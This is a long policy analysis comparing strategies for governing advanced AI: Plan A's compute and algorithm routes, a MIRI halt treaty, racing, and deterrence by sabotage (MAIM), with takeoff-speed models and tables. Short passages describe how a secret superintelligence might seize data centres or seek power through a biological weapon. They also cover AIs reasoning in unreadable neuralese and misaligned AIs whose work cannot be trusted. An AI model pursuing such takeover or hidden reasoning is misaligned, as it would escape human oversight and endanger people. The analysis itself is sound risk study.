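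Leaks are a bigger problem on the algorithm route because nearly all progress would take a form that others can copy. One of the plan's co-authors estimates that fully public research would leak 67% of algorithmic progress, which brings the total leak to 38%. If algorithms supplied all the progress, the total would be 67%. A covert project with 30 times less compute than the frontier could then complete a one-year takeoff in about three and a half years, compared with about nine under the strictest secrecy. The algorithm route therefore conflicts with Plan A's public research, and Davidson would tighten security. Outside scientists would then know much less about whether the leading AIs were safe. Published methods could also improve models whose weights are already public, and no later agreement could recall those models.

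Davidson's other remedies would make the algorithms less useful to whoever copied them. One is to favour scale-dependent algorithms such as the transformer, which brought 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. But a covert project need not be very small. With 500,000 H100e running for three months at a third of full speed, it could perform about 10^27 operations, ten times as many as the largest runs today. If legal developers had 200 times as many chips between them, their biggest runs would be at most about 200 times larger than the covert project's. In the MIT experiments, cutting compute a hundredfold reduced the transformer's gain from 28-fold to 6-fold. A method as scale-dependent as the transformer might therefore give a covert project about a fifth of its full benefit, so favouring such methods would offer useful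 but incomplete protection.

The scale-dependence of algorithms would protect the compute route better, because Plan A's largest runs reach 10^32 operations in 2035, about 100,000 times what this covert project could manage. Scale-dependence therefore makes algorithms on the compute route harder to steal as well as harder to restrain.

Another remedy is to design software and chips together, so that the best software runs very slowly on a covert project's hardware. This is hard to combine with a freeze, because legal developers would have the same kinds of chip as those that went missing. Governments would have to let factories replace old chips with specialised ones while keeping the total constant, and make sure nobody diverted the old ones.

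The algorithm route would also bring sooner the systems that reason in neuralese, which people can't easily read. Davidson accepts this but argues that the world will have to learn to align such systems eventually. On the compute route, very capable AIs that reason in readable text would help to align them. On the algorithm route, the readable AIs helping would be weaker, but there would be less overhang to worry about if people needed to stop and check. The alternative is a permanent ban on neuralese, which would leave a dangerous method available to anyone who broke the ban, although Davidson thinks aligned AIs might be able to enforce it indefinitely.

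The reader on Forethought's site regards the algorithm route as clearly worse because algorithms are much less predictable than chips. An unexpected method that learned continually from little data could carry AI past the milestone before anyone had prepared. The United States and China would also have to agree on which research to allow, without a simple quantity to count. These objections are strong if the route relies on judging ideas, but weaker if the parties limit research compute and let developers choose what to study. The parties would then lose most of their ability to steer developers towards algorithms that are safer or harder to steal.

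### Which route to try first

Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. He favours starting with algorithms because governments could switch routes more easily later. They will learn over time whether inspectors can find covert projects, whether researchers can align neuralese systems and whether the threat to destroy data centres is credible. If the algorithm route proves too dangerous, they can build more chips, whereas abandoning the compute route would mean dismantling valuable data centres and factories, which the owners will resist.

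The AI Futures Project could reply that Plan A prepares for destroying chips. But governments would most want to reverse course after finding that they could not destroy the chips reliably, so they would lack this safeguard when they needed it.

Switching from algorithms to chips is also difficult. Factories take years to build, and a long ban on new ones would scatter the engineers and suppliers they need. Davidson acknowledges that the switch would take time. A more serious problem is that nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has spread. If governments spent five years improving algorithms and then expanded computing power, every new chip would run the better algorithms. An overhang built at that stage could be more dangerous than one built at the start, and covert projects would have copied much of the progress by then. Davidson accounts for how hard it is to get rid of chips, but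 gives too little weight to the same problem with algorithms.

The argument is stronger as a reason to delay the chip expansion. At fivefold growth a year, one year of building would make a later takeoff about three times faster under the five-times rule, and two years would make it nearly ten times faster. The chance to turn back easily would be gone within a year or two, probably before anyone had properly tested the inspections. Governments could instead hold both chips and algorithms roughly constant while they test the inspections and the shutdown mechanism. Plan A already includes such a pause. In its scenario, scaling resumes in January 2030 because governments quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, and the AI Futures Project says they should stay paused if they are not. Also requiring confidence that data centres can be destroyed would address much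 of Davidson's concern without committing the world to faster algorithms.

Delay is risky because an agreement with a 7% yearly risk of breakdown may collapse before governments can use what they learn. A year of testing would be worth that risk if it prevented an expansion that nobody could reverse. Five years of testing would use up half of Plan A's planned slowdown.

### What a faster takeoff or a longer hold would change

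On the compute route, a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to a violation. If an unrestrained takeoff would last five years, going from TED-AI to superintelligence might take ten months instead of two. With 2035 chips, it would take between two and ten days, depending on whether the five-times rule or Kokotajlo's guess is closer. Inspectors who raised the alarm within a day would have a chance. If the unrestrained takeoff would last one year, they would have to notice the violation within hours, and if it would last a few weeks, the threat of destruction would probably fail.

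In a fast takeoff, the algorithm route handles a breakdown better than the compute route, but it is more vulnerable to covert projects. If research on the algorithm route is fully public, a covert project with 200 times less compute than the frontier could finish within a ten-year pause if an unrestrained takeoff would last less than about nine months. On the compute route, it could do so only if the takeoff would last under five months, because less of the progress leaks. Strict secrecy would lower the algorithm route's threshold to about three and a half months. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has to decide whether it is more confident that it can keep algorithms secret or that it can destroy data centres within hours.

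On the compute route, a longer hold worsens the overhang, but less than the early expansion does. Chip growth is much slower by then, so each extra year at the milestone would make a later takeoff only about 1.4 times faster, compared with three times faster for each year of rapid building. Governments could prevent this further increase by freezing the number of chips when the hold begins. They would still have 1,000 times as many chips as in 2030, so AIs could do a lot of safety research each year and a short hold might be enough.

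On the algorithm route, a longer hold adds no chips. If half the chips wore out every five years and factories didn't replace them, each five years of waiting would make takeoff after a breakdown about 1.6 times slower. But the AIs would also do less safety research, so the hold would have to be longer to achieve the same result. In the meantime, more algorithms would leak, and someone would have more time to discover a method that needs few chips.

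## Halting outright, racing and deterring rivals

Governments that don't want to advance AI jointly could stop frontier development, race to build superintelligence first, or threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead.

### The terms of a halt

The most detailed plan for a full halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of AI takeover. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the number of operations a training run can use.

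| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

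Today's largest training runs use about 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, including those with public weights, but could not retrain them on a large scale. Rodriguez and Cox report that AI frozen at today's level would still, over 20 years, change the economy about as much as the internet did.

Owners would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. A hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the legal limit and almost 1,000 years to match today's largest training runs. Keeping the chips in a few places would also make them easier to watch and, in a crisis, to destroy.

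Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits by getting more capability out of each operation. Governments could respond to steady progress by lowering the limits, but a sudden advance might come without warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and checking the methods used in permitted training runs.

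### When a halt has to begin

A halt on these terms works only if it begins before takeoff. The draft restricts training, but an AI that could already automate AI research would be dangerous to run even without further training. MIRI says governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

The speed takeoff would have had matters much less if the halt begins in time. If it begins late, the 120 days for moving chips would use up a third of a one-year takeoff, and a three-week takeoff would be over before most of the chips had arrived. Governments that expect a fast takeoff need to have located the chips and trained the inspectors before they see clear signs of danger.

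Every country with a serious AI industry would also have to take part in a halt. MIRI thinks that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### A covert project when everyone else stands still

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A wouldn't dismantle the chip industry instead. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project could matter more if everyone else had stopped developing AI. A country with 100,000 hidden chips might then get ahead of the world, whereas under Plan A the same chips would give it little advantage over legal developers.

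In three months at a third of full speed, 100,000 H100e could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is 200 times MIRI's legal limit, but Plan A's largest training runs in 2035 would use 500,000 times as many.

In the author's scenario, a halt that began in 2030 is still in force in 2040, and talks on restarting AI development are making no progress. By then, a covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. It is a few years from automating AI research and would probably reach superintelligence a few years after that.

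The slow progress up to 2040 is plausible. Until AI automates research, people do most of the thinking, so a shortage of chips slows research less. The researchers questioned for *AI 2027* expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a thousandth of the frontier's research compute would be about five times slower (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.2). In ten years it would make two years' worth of progress, which at MIRI's assumed rate would make its algorithms about ten times more efficient.

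The quick finish is plausible only if takeoff is fast. Once AIs do the research, the five-times rule suggests that a project with a thousandth of the compute would need about 125 times as long. A takeoff that takes three weeks with full compute would take this project about seven years, and one that takes a year would take it more than a century.

The reader replied that dismantling the chip industry would also cut off the covert project's supply of chips. If half its chips wore out every five years and it couldn't replace them, it would have only 25,000 left in 2040. With so few chips, even a takeoff that would otherwise take three weeks would take about 19 years, and the remaining chips would fail too soon for the project to finish. MIRI's draft gives less protection because it lets people keep existing chips and tracks new ones instead of banning them, so a covert project might find replacements.

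The reader also thought a secret superintelligence would have less to seize after a halt. Under Plan A, it might take over a few percent of the world's huge data centres and connect them to an existing army of robots. After a halt, it would first have to build factories and robots, which other countries would probably notice and bomb. This argument assumes the AI could not find a less visible route to power, such as a biological weapon.

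### What happens if the halt fails

MIRI acknowledges that a country with its chips intact might break out of the agreement quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments had dismantled the chips and their supply chain, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The reader estimated 10 to 20 years and thought governments could use that time to revive the agreement. No other strategy leaves so much time after a breakdown, but governments would have to give up an industry that many products depend on.

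A member of the AI Futures Project objected that a long delay is worth much less if nobody uses capable AIs during it. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would at least have had three years of help from improving AIs, whereas a halt that collapsed at the same point would have given them little besides extra time. One of Plan A's co-authors also thinks a halt is somewhat more likely to collapse, because it would go without better AIs that could help invent technologies to make cheating easier to detect.

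The reader was instead counting on politics to improve. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development far more safely. This argument supports a halt lasting generations, but it is of little use to a government that expects the agreement to last ten years.

MIRI also doubts that AIs near human level would solve the alignment problem. They might not be clever enough, and cleverer ones would be more dangerous to build. If they were misaligned, people might not be able to get useful work out of them. Someone who shares these doubts would expect to lose little safety research by halting early. A ban on new training also has the advantage that governments can enforce it without continually judging which advances are safe, as they must under Plan A.

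### Whether a halt has an exit

MIRI's draft suggests conditions for ending the halt, although critics say the proposal has no exit plan. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough, so it wants an agreement that could last for decades.

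Defenders add that the agreement creates a body that can loosen the rules once developers make a convincing case for safety. A co-author of Plan A replied that this would bring the world back to Plan A, and that the halt would meanwhile have slowed the research needed to make such a case.

The voting rules make it hard to end a halt deliberately. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and can make changes only by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days. If one government wanted to resume development and the other refused, the halt would continue unless the first left the agreement. At the constant 7% yearly risk of breakdown used earlier, only about one agreement in eight would last 30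 years, so a halt meant to last that long would probably end in collapse.

Whether a halt ends on purpose or collapses matters for the other objection, that takeoff would be too fast after a long halt. Defenders of a halt point out that governments that ended it on purpose could still raise capability slowly. After a collapse, nobody would control the pace, and the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on the number of chips. *AI 2040*'s version of Plan S lets chip factories keep growing slowly, which another reader considered a mistake. Even at 10% growth a year, the world would have 17 times as many chips after 30 years, and a one-year takeoff would shrink to about seven weeks. Freezing the stock of chips would prevent this speedup.

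The review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the danger depends mainly on how well people understand alignment. If so, a fast takeoff after 30 years of productive alignment research could be safer than a slow takeoff today. But a halt that also slowed alignment research would not bring that benefit.

Some supporters would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that humans could solve alignment themselves. The scenario author who discussed covert projects thought it would take at least 40 years to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially, because most parents would wait to see how the first generation turned out. A small group of enhanced researchers might come sooner, but the author pointed out that many people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

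### Racing and then spending the lead

A country without an agreement could develop AI as fast as possible until its systems were nearly dangerous, then pause to work on safety until its closest rival had almost caught up. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes Plan C as using some of the country's lead in this way. Plan B would also sabotage China, which could lengthen the lead.

MIRI puts the American lead over China at about six months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. The government could try to widen the gap by spending more. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that spends the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. After three years, the project could train a model using about 10^29 operations, roughly two years earlier than otherwise expected. But its lead in ability would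 be shorter than two years if rivals copied its methods, and it would gain less if private companies were already spending on that scale.

The faster takeoff is, the more a given lead helps a country that wants to win. Suppose the United States begins takeoff six months before China and they progress equally fast. In a five-year takeoff, China would be six months from superintelligence when the United States reached it. In a one-year takeoff, China would be halfway through. In a three-week takeoff, China would not start for another five months, by which time an American superintelligence might be able to stop it.

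A country that uses its lead to work on safety has at most six months in every case. Capable AIs could do years' worth of safety research in that time, but in a fast takeoff, the country could use the time only if it knew almost exactly how far behind its rival was. Suppose the United States paused for three months because it thought China was six months behind, when China was actually two months behind. If takeoff took three weeks, China could start and finish it before the pause ended. In a five-year takeoff, the same mistake would put the United States about a month behind, with years to recover. A government unsure of its lead would be reluctant to pause at all.

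Theft could also erase the lead. If China stole the weights of a TED-AI system, it would skip most of takeoff. In the scenario, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so the last two months of work would take China about ten months. But the United States has that full advantage only if its government pools its companies' chips. Otherwise the nearest competitor may be another American company a few weeks behind, and a pause by the leader alone would be very short.

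In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect competition to make governments reckless. Officials who thought losing to a rival was worse than losing control of AI might accept a chance of disaster above 10%. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### Deterrence by sabotage

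Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that China would let the United States try to win unopposed. If the American project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of the United States, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger too. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each country holds back because it expects its rivals to disable any attempt at dominance.

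*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that relations between the leading AI powers are already described by mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction applies the same idea through a treaty, which MAIM doesn't need.

The sabotage could escalate gradually. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then tamper with its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack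 for the start of a wider war.

Data centres are hard to protect against all this. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. An underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Deterrence still fails if the rival builds superintelligence before anyone acts. Suppose a government needs three months to learn that a rival has automated AI research, and another month to agree on an attack and carry it out. The attack would come less than a tenth of the way through a five-year takeoff, and a third of the way through a one-year takeoff. In a three-week takeoff, the rival would already have had superintelligence for three months.

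Hendrycks and colleagues expect something close to the one-year case. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. Deterrence could work at that speed, but only with quick decisions and good intelligence about rivals.

Satellites can spot a new data centre, but a takeoff on existing chips needs no construction, so governments would have to find out what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most companies, where one unknown flaw in a phone or messaging app could be enough to let spies in. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other country's cooperation. A rival could also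 improve its security as takeoff approached, so governments that can spy on it easily today might not get a warning later.

Deciding when to attack would also be hard, because AI takes over research gradually, as it has been doing at Anthropic. A government that waited for proof of a bid for dominance might wait too long, but if it acted on early signs, it might attack an ordinary company's data centre. The faster it expected takeoff to be, the earlier it would have to strike, on weaker evidence. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules.

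They do not intend the standoff to last for decades, and it might not, partly because they also encourage countries to make more chips and use AI to strengthen their economies and armies. Under the five-times rule, if the stock of chips doubled every year, a one-year takeoff would shrink to about a month after five years. A government that could once have acted in time would then be too late, unless its spying and decision-making had become about ten times faster.

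MAIM is therefore better suited to a wait of a few years, during which countries negotiate something more durable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give countries a reason to accept inspections. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and countries would not trust a treaty without verification or the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both. Enforcement would start with sanctions, and governments could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

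Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a list of strategies that groups deterrence with a moratorium. In that version of deterrence, the United States halts its own frontier development above set thresholds. Rivals would then have less reason to see its threats as a way of winning the race, but the United States would give up the chance to use its lead.

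## Whether the ranking holds when the assumptions change

One of Plan A's co-authors puts the chance of a great future at 95% under a well-run Plan A, 50% under a uniform compute cap and 20% under racing. These estimates cover only a single pause length (ten years) and one view of how takeoff would go, and they leave out the full halt and the algorithm route.

The AI Futures Project says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival to Plan A as a scenario in nearly as much depth, so the rivals may have problems that nobody has noticed. The group thinks four alternatives might compete with Plan A. The first is a full halt. The second is a treaty limiting each country's chips, much as arms treaties limit missiles. The third is a single international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with all other developers kept well behind it. The fourth is strict regulation at home, followed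 by an international deal only if other countries fail to regulate too. If takeoff had to be slowed by years, this fourth plan would need to become international quickly with an American lead of about six months.

### What would change the order

A member of the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a full halt but thinks the two would be close in value, and the halt perhaps better, if the deal were very unlikely to weaken. Even then, this person would want AI development to resume within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain threats during the halt.

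The same person puts the chance that the deal dissolves or loses much of its effect within five years at 35–40%, with wide error bars. The team's estimate for ten years is 50%. Together, these estimates imply a yearly risk of about 9% in the first five years and 4% in the next five. Plan A's holding period falls in the second five years, so waiting at the milestone would be less risky than under a constant yearly risk of 7%. In the earlier example, where failure cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, another year of waiting would lower the chance of success by about four percentage points instead of five.

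Views about alignment can also reverse the ranking. MIRI's researchers have compared a halt with light regulation, an American national project and mutual threats of sabotage, and consider the risk unacceptable in all but the halt. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

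*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, similarly argues that even if nobody can ever align superintelligence, better AIs could supply evidence of misalignment and help governments move to a more stable halt. On both accounts, Plan A could be the first stage of a halt. But governments that switched to a halt would already have built the extra chips, and would have to destroy them or guard them for as long as the halt lasted.

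Some people, at the other extreme, don't expect superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong but says they should oppose Plan A, since they would be making large sacrifices to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

### A slow takeoff can favour either route

Davidson worries most about the overhang in a world where scarce compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a world without a rapid takeoff, but their model has different implications for the two routes.

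One paper starts from the fact that training compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Because it also ties algorithmic progress to spending on compute, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task length. The paper offers some experimental evidence for this, which it describes as limited.

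If they are right, the algorithm route is almost the same as a full halt. Once governments froze compute, AI would stop improving no matter what research they allowed, except for what companies could gain by moving existing chips into research. Only the compute route would give researchers better AIs to work with during the agreement. A breakdown of the agreement would still be dangerous, because companies could put the whole stockpile of chips to work at once, but the jump in capability would end when they ran out of idle chips.

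A government that expects a slow takeoff therefore also needs to know why it would be slow. Whitfill and colleagues assume the reason in their model, so the model can't show which reason is correct. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is consistent with both kinds of world.

### Where the compute and algorithm routes tie

The following model is a simple illustration, and most of its inputs are assumptions. Let p be the chance that an agreement breaks down, g the chance of a good outcome if it lasts, and b the chance of a good outcome if it breaks down. The overall chance of a good outcome is:

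(1 − p) · g + p · b

With C for the compute route and A for the algorithm route, the two are equally good when p equals:

p* = (gC − gA) / [(gC − gA) + (bA − bC)]

Here gC − gA is the benefit of the extra chips while the agreement lasts, which comes mainly from providing enough compute for safer methods. bA − bC is the harm the chips do after the agreement breaks down. The compute route is better if the chance of breakdown is below p*.

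Suppose a lasting agreement leads to a good outcome 90% of the time on the compute route and 80% on the algorithm route. Suppose also that a race after a breakdown ends well 20% of the time without extra chips, the same as the published estimate for racing, and 10% with them. Then p* is 50%. If half of all agreements break down within ten years, the compute route is better for pauses shorter than ten years and the algorithm route is better for longer ones.

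The table repeats the calculation for a mild takeoff and a deadly one. Without an agreement, people would often survive the mild takeoff but almost never the deadly one. The last two columns add leaks and then a partly reliable way of destroying chips.

| Takeoff | Good outcome after breakdown, algorithm route | Good outcome after breakdown, compute route | Routes tie at | With leaks | With leaks and some destruction of chips |
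|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 30% | 4 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 10 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| Deadly | 5% | 2% | 21 years | 29 years | 38 years |

The compute route does best when takeoff is deadly, which fits Davidson's point that extra chips do the most harm where a race might have gone well. When takeoff is mild, even a fairly small risk of breakdown outweighs the benefits of extra chips.

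The leaks column assumes that the algorithm route adds 15 percentage points to the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that outcomes after a breakdown are about 1.3 times as good as those after a covert project wins. In the middle case, being overtaken would therefore end well about 15% of the time, and the leaks would lower gA from 80% to about 70%. The table applies this ten-point reduction to all three cases.

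The last column also assumes that governments destroy the extra chips in half of all breakdowns, and that in those cases the world ends up as it would have under the algorithm route. Halving the harm from the overhang moves the point where the two routes tie as far as doubling the benefit of the chips does, because only the ratio of harm to benefit matters.

### When leaks matter

The ten-point penalty for leaks doesn't apply at every takeoff speed. For a covert project with 200 times less compute than the frontier, the choice of route affects whether it finishes within a ten-year pause only if an unrestrained takeoff would last about five to nine months.

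For a project with 30 times less compute, the corresponding range is about 18 to 34 months. A five-year takeoff is outside both ranges, so if a mild takeoff lasted five years, the tie would be at about four years instead of seven.

A one-year takeoff also lies outside both, but the result depends on the size of the project. The smaller project fails on either route. The larger one needs about seven years on the compute route and three and a half on the algorithm route, so unless investigators find it, it finishes before a ten-year pause ends on either route. In a five-year pause, it finishes in time only on the algorithm route. Investigators also have about twice as long to detect it on the compute route, which is a reason to keep some penalty even where both projects would eventually finish.

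### How fragile the tie is

The model treats every breakdown on the compute route as equally harmful, although few extra chips would exist in the first years. If breakdowns in the first three years did no additional harm and later ones did the full amount, the basic ties would move from 4, 10 and 21 years to about 7, 13 and 24.

The effects are mixed if an agreement's risk of failing falls as it ages. If the risk is 9% a year for the first five years and 4% a year after that, the tie comes after about three years when takeoff is mild and 27 when it is deadly. The tie stays at ten years in the middle case, because half of all agreements fail by then whether or not the risk falls.

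The comparison changes more when the two routes are given different chances of breakdown. Davidson expects the overhang to make a pause less stable. Members of the AI Futures Project expect more capable AIs to help stabilise it, though one of them says AI progress could also destabilise it. A critic thinks that pausing before AIs become dangerous gives the parties a natural line to defend, and that a deal weakens once they cross it.

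A modest difference in stability changes the result. In the middle case, each route has an overall chance of 50% over ten years if half of all agreements break down. The compute route's chance would fall to 42% if the overhang raised its breakdown risk to 60%, and rise to 58% if better AIs lowered that risk to 40%.

The compute route's advantage in a deadly takeoff is especially fragile. Over ten years, it has a 46% chance of success, compared with about 43% for the algorithm route, but raising its breakdown risk from 50% to 54% would erase that advantage. When takeoff is deadly, almost all of an agreement's value depends on its survival, so a route that makes breakdown slightly more likely loses most of its advantage. In a mild takeoff, the compute route would need to cut its breakdown risk from 50% to 33% to match the algorithm route.

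No one has a good estimate of this difference in stability. The AI Futures Project lists the historical failure rate of such agreements as a subject for further work, and notes that Plan A would be a much bigger deal than past treaties. Those treaties also provide little evidence about how building more chips would affect a deal's stability.

### Adding a halt and racing

The same formula can compare the compute route with a full halt. A halt does not leave behind a larger stock of chips, so the chance of a good outcome after a breakdown is at least as high as on the algorithm route. The comparison then depends on how much a halt loses by going without help from better AIs.

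In the middle case, with equal breakdown risks, the compute route is better over five years only if AI help adds at least 4 percentage points to the chance of success. The threshold rises to 10 points over ten years and 30 over twenty. In a mild takeoff, the three thresholds triple to 12, 30 and 90 points. In a deadly one, they fall to about 1, 3 and 9.

The published odds suggest that the benefit of AI help could be large. A well-run Plan A scores 45 points better than a uniform cap, though part of that gap comes from better regulation. If a halt lost all 45 points, the compute route would be better for pauses of up to about 25 years in the middle case. Someone who shares MIRI's doubts that AIs near human level can solve alignment might put the benefit near zero, and would then prefer a halt for any length of pause. The result therefore depends more on how much AI help is assumed to contribute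 than on any plausible change in pause length.

One critic gives the low estimate because they think the tasks AIs are good at, or are becoming good at, are not the ones holding alignment research back. The early years of an agreement could test this. If AIs sped up other research but made little difference to alignment, the case for raising capability further would weaken before the milestone was reached.

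An agreement that improves the odds while it lasts is better than racing, however likely it is to fail, as long as its breakdown leaves the world no worse off than racing would have. The algorithm route meets this condition in all three cases of the model.

Whether the compute route is better than racing depends on the length of the pause, because of the overhang. In the deadly case, it is better for pauses of up to about 49 years, and in the middle case for pauses of up to 30. In the mild case, it only matches racing at ten years and is worse for longer pauses. If racing already had a 90% chance of ending well, neither route could improve on it under these assumptions.

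An agreement could also use up political will or a cautious country's lead. Suppose this reduced the chance of a good outcome after a breakdown on the algorithm route from 60% to 50% in the mild case. Racing would then be the better choice for pauses longer than about 16 years. The same reduction would matter less in the other cases, where racing is unlikely to succeed.

### How takeoff changes the cost of waiting

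The danger of takeoff also affects how long the parties should stay at the milestone. Suppose that if the parties built superintelligence today, there would be an 80% chance of it going well. Under the lower risks assumed for the second half of the agreement, the chance that the deal breaks down or a covert project overtakes it is about 6% per year.

On the algorithm route, another year of waiting would then lose about one percentage point in a mild takeoff, four in the middle case and five in a deadly one. On the compute route, it would lose about three, four and a half, and five points in the same three cases. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety research gains more than that. The parties have the most freedom to wait in a mild takeoff on the algorithm route, because a failure there would do the least damage.

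This seems to conflict with the idea that a more dangerous technology deserves a longer pause. The calculation starts from the same 80% chance of success in every case, but if takeoff is deadly, reaching 80% would probably take much more research. The parties would then have good reason to pause until they reached 80%, and less reason to continue the pause after that.

A fast takeoff makes long holds riskier in another way. In the few-week takeoff case, a covert project could finish in five months to two and a half years, so the yearly risk would be far above 2% until investigators had ruled out such a project. A five-year hold would make sense only with very good detection.

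### Regulators, goals and hardware

The published odds for Plan A assume that governments run it well. A critic who thinks a halt is much easier to achieve says Plan A makes sense only if governance turns out surprisingly good. But Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, since verification and very strong transparency are enough for much of the benefit.

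The model gives a rough estimate of how bad regulation could be before Plan A loses its advantage over a uniform cap. In the middle case, a uniform cap that has a 50% chance of success if it lasts has a 35% overall chance over ten years. The compute route has the same overall chance if its chance of success while the agreement lasts falls from 90% to 60%. If bad regulation lowered that chance below 60%, a blunt limit on compute would be better than trying to steer development.

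The ranking can also depend on what people count as failure. One commenter thinks a halt is modestly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction but better at preventing permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but control only a tiny part of the future. Someone who accepts these forecasts and cares almost entirely about survival could therefore prefer Plan A, while someone who also cares about disempowerment could prefer a halt. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. This can't be compared directly with the co-author's 95% chance of a great future, because some outcomes are neither great nor catastrophic.

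The starting date matters to all the agreements, because a covert project has less work left to do if the agreement starts late. But in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project expects political support to grow as AI affects the world more. Waiting for that support could therefore move the world into a faster takeoff case.

Every strategy that relies on counting chips also depends on AI continuing to need them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that analogue hardware, which uses physical processes to calculate directly, could be a million to ten billion times as efficient and might begin to spread around 2030 to 2035. This is one person's forecast, but a much smaller gain would undermine an agreement. Under the five-times rule, hardware a thousand times as efficient would make a covert project about 125 times faster, shortening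 a 40-year takeoff to about four months.

Fist and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by looking for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than feared. They ask that a measure:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the severe risks prove unlikely
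- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They find 23 measures that qualify, including work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. The compute route, the algorithm route and a halt would all need that technology, so governments can develop it before choosing among them. The strategies themselves do less well by these criteria. Stopping frontier development would be very costly if the danger proved small. The algorithm route would require a broad ban on new data centres, which Fist and colleagues give as an example of a poorly reasoned reaction to AI.

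### The five strategies in three takeoff cases

The final table gives each strategy's overall chance of a good outcome under the illustration's assumptions. It uses the mild figures for the slow case, the middle figures for the one-year case and the deadly figures for the few-week case. A slow takeoff gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, though it isn't necessarily safe.

A short hold is five years, as in Plan A, and a long one is fifteen. Each follows five years of slower development, so the full pauses last ten and twenty years. Entries marked "P" come from published odds, and the rest come from reasoning. For every agreement, the risk of breakdown is the published 50% per decade.

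| Strategy | Slow, short hold | Slow, long hold | One-year, short hold | One-year, long hold | Few-week, short hold | Few-week, long hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute route | 60% | 45% | 50% | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Algorithm route | 70% | 65% | 45–50% | 33–35% | 38–43% | 21–24% |
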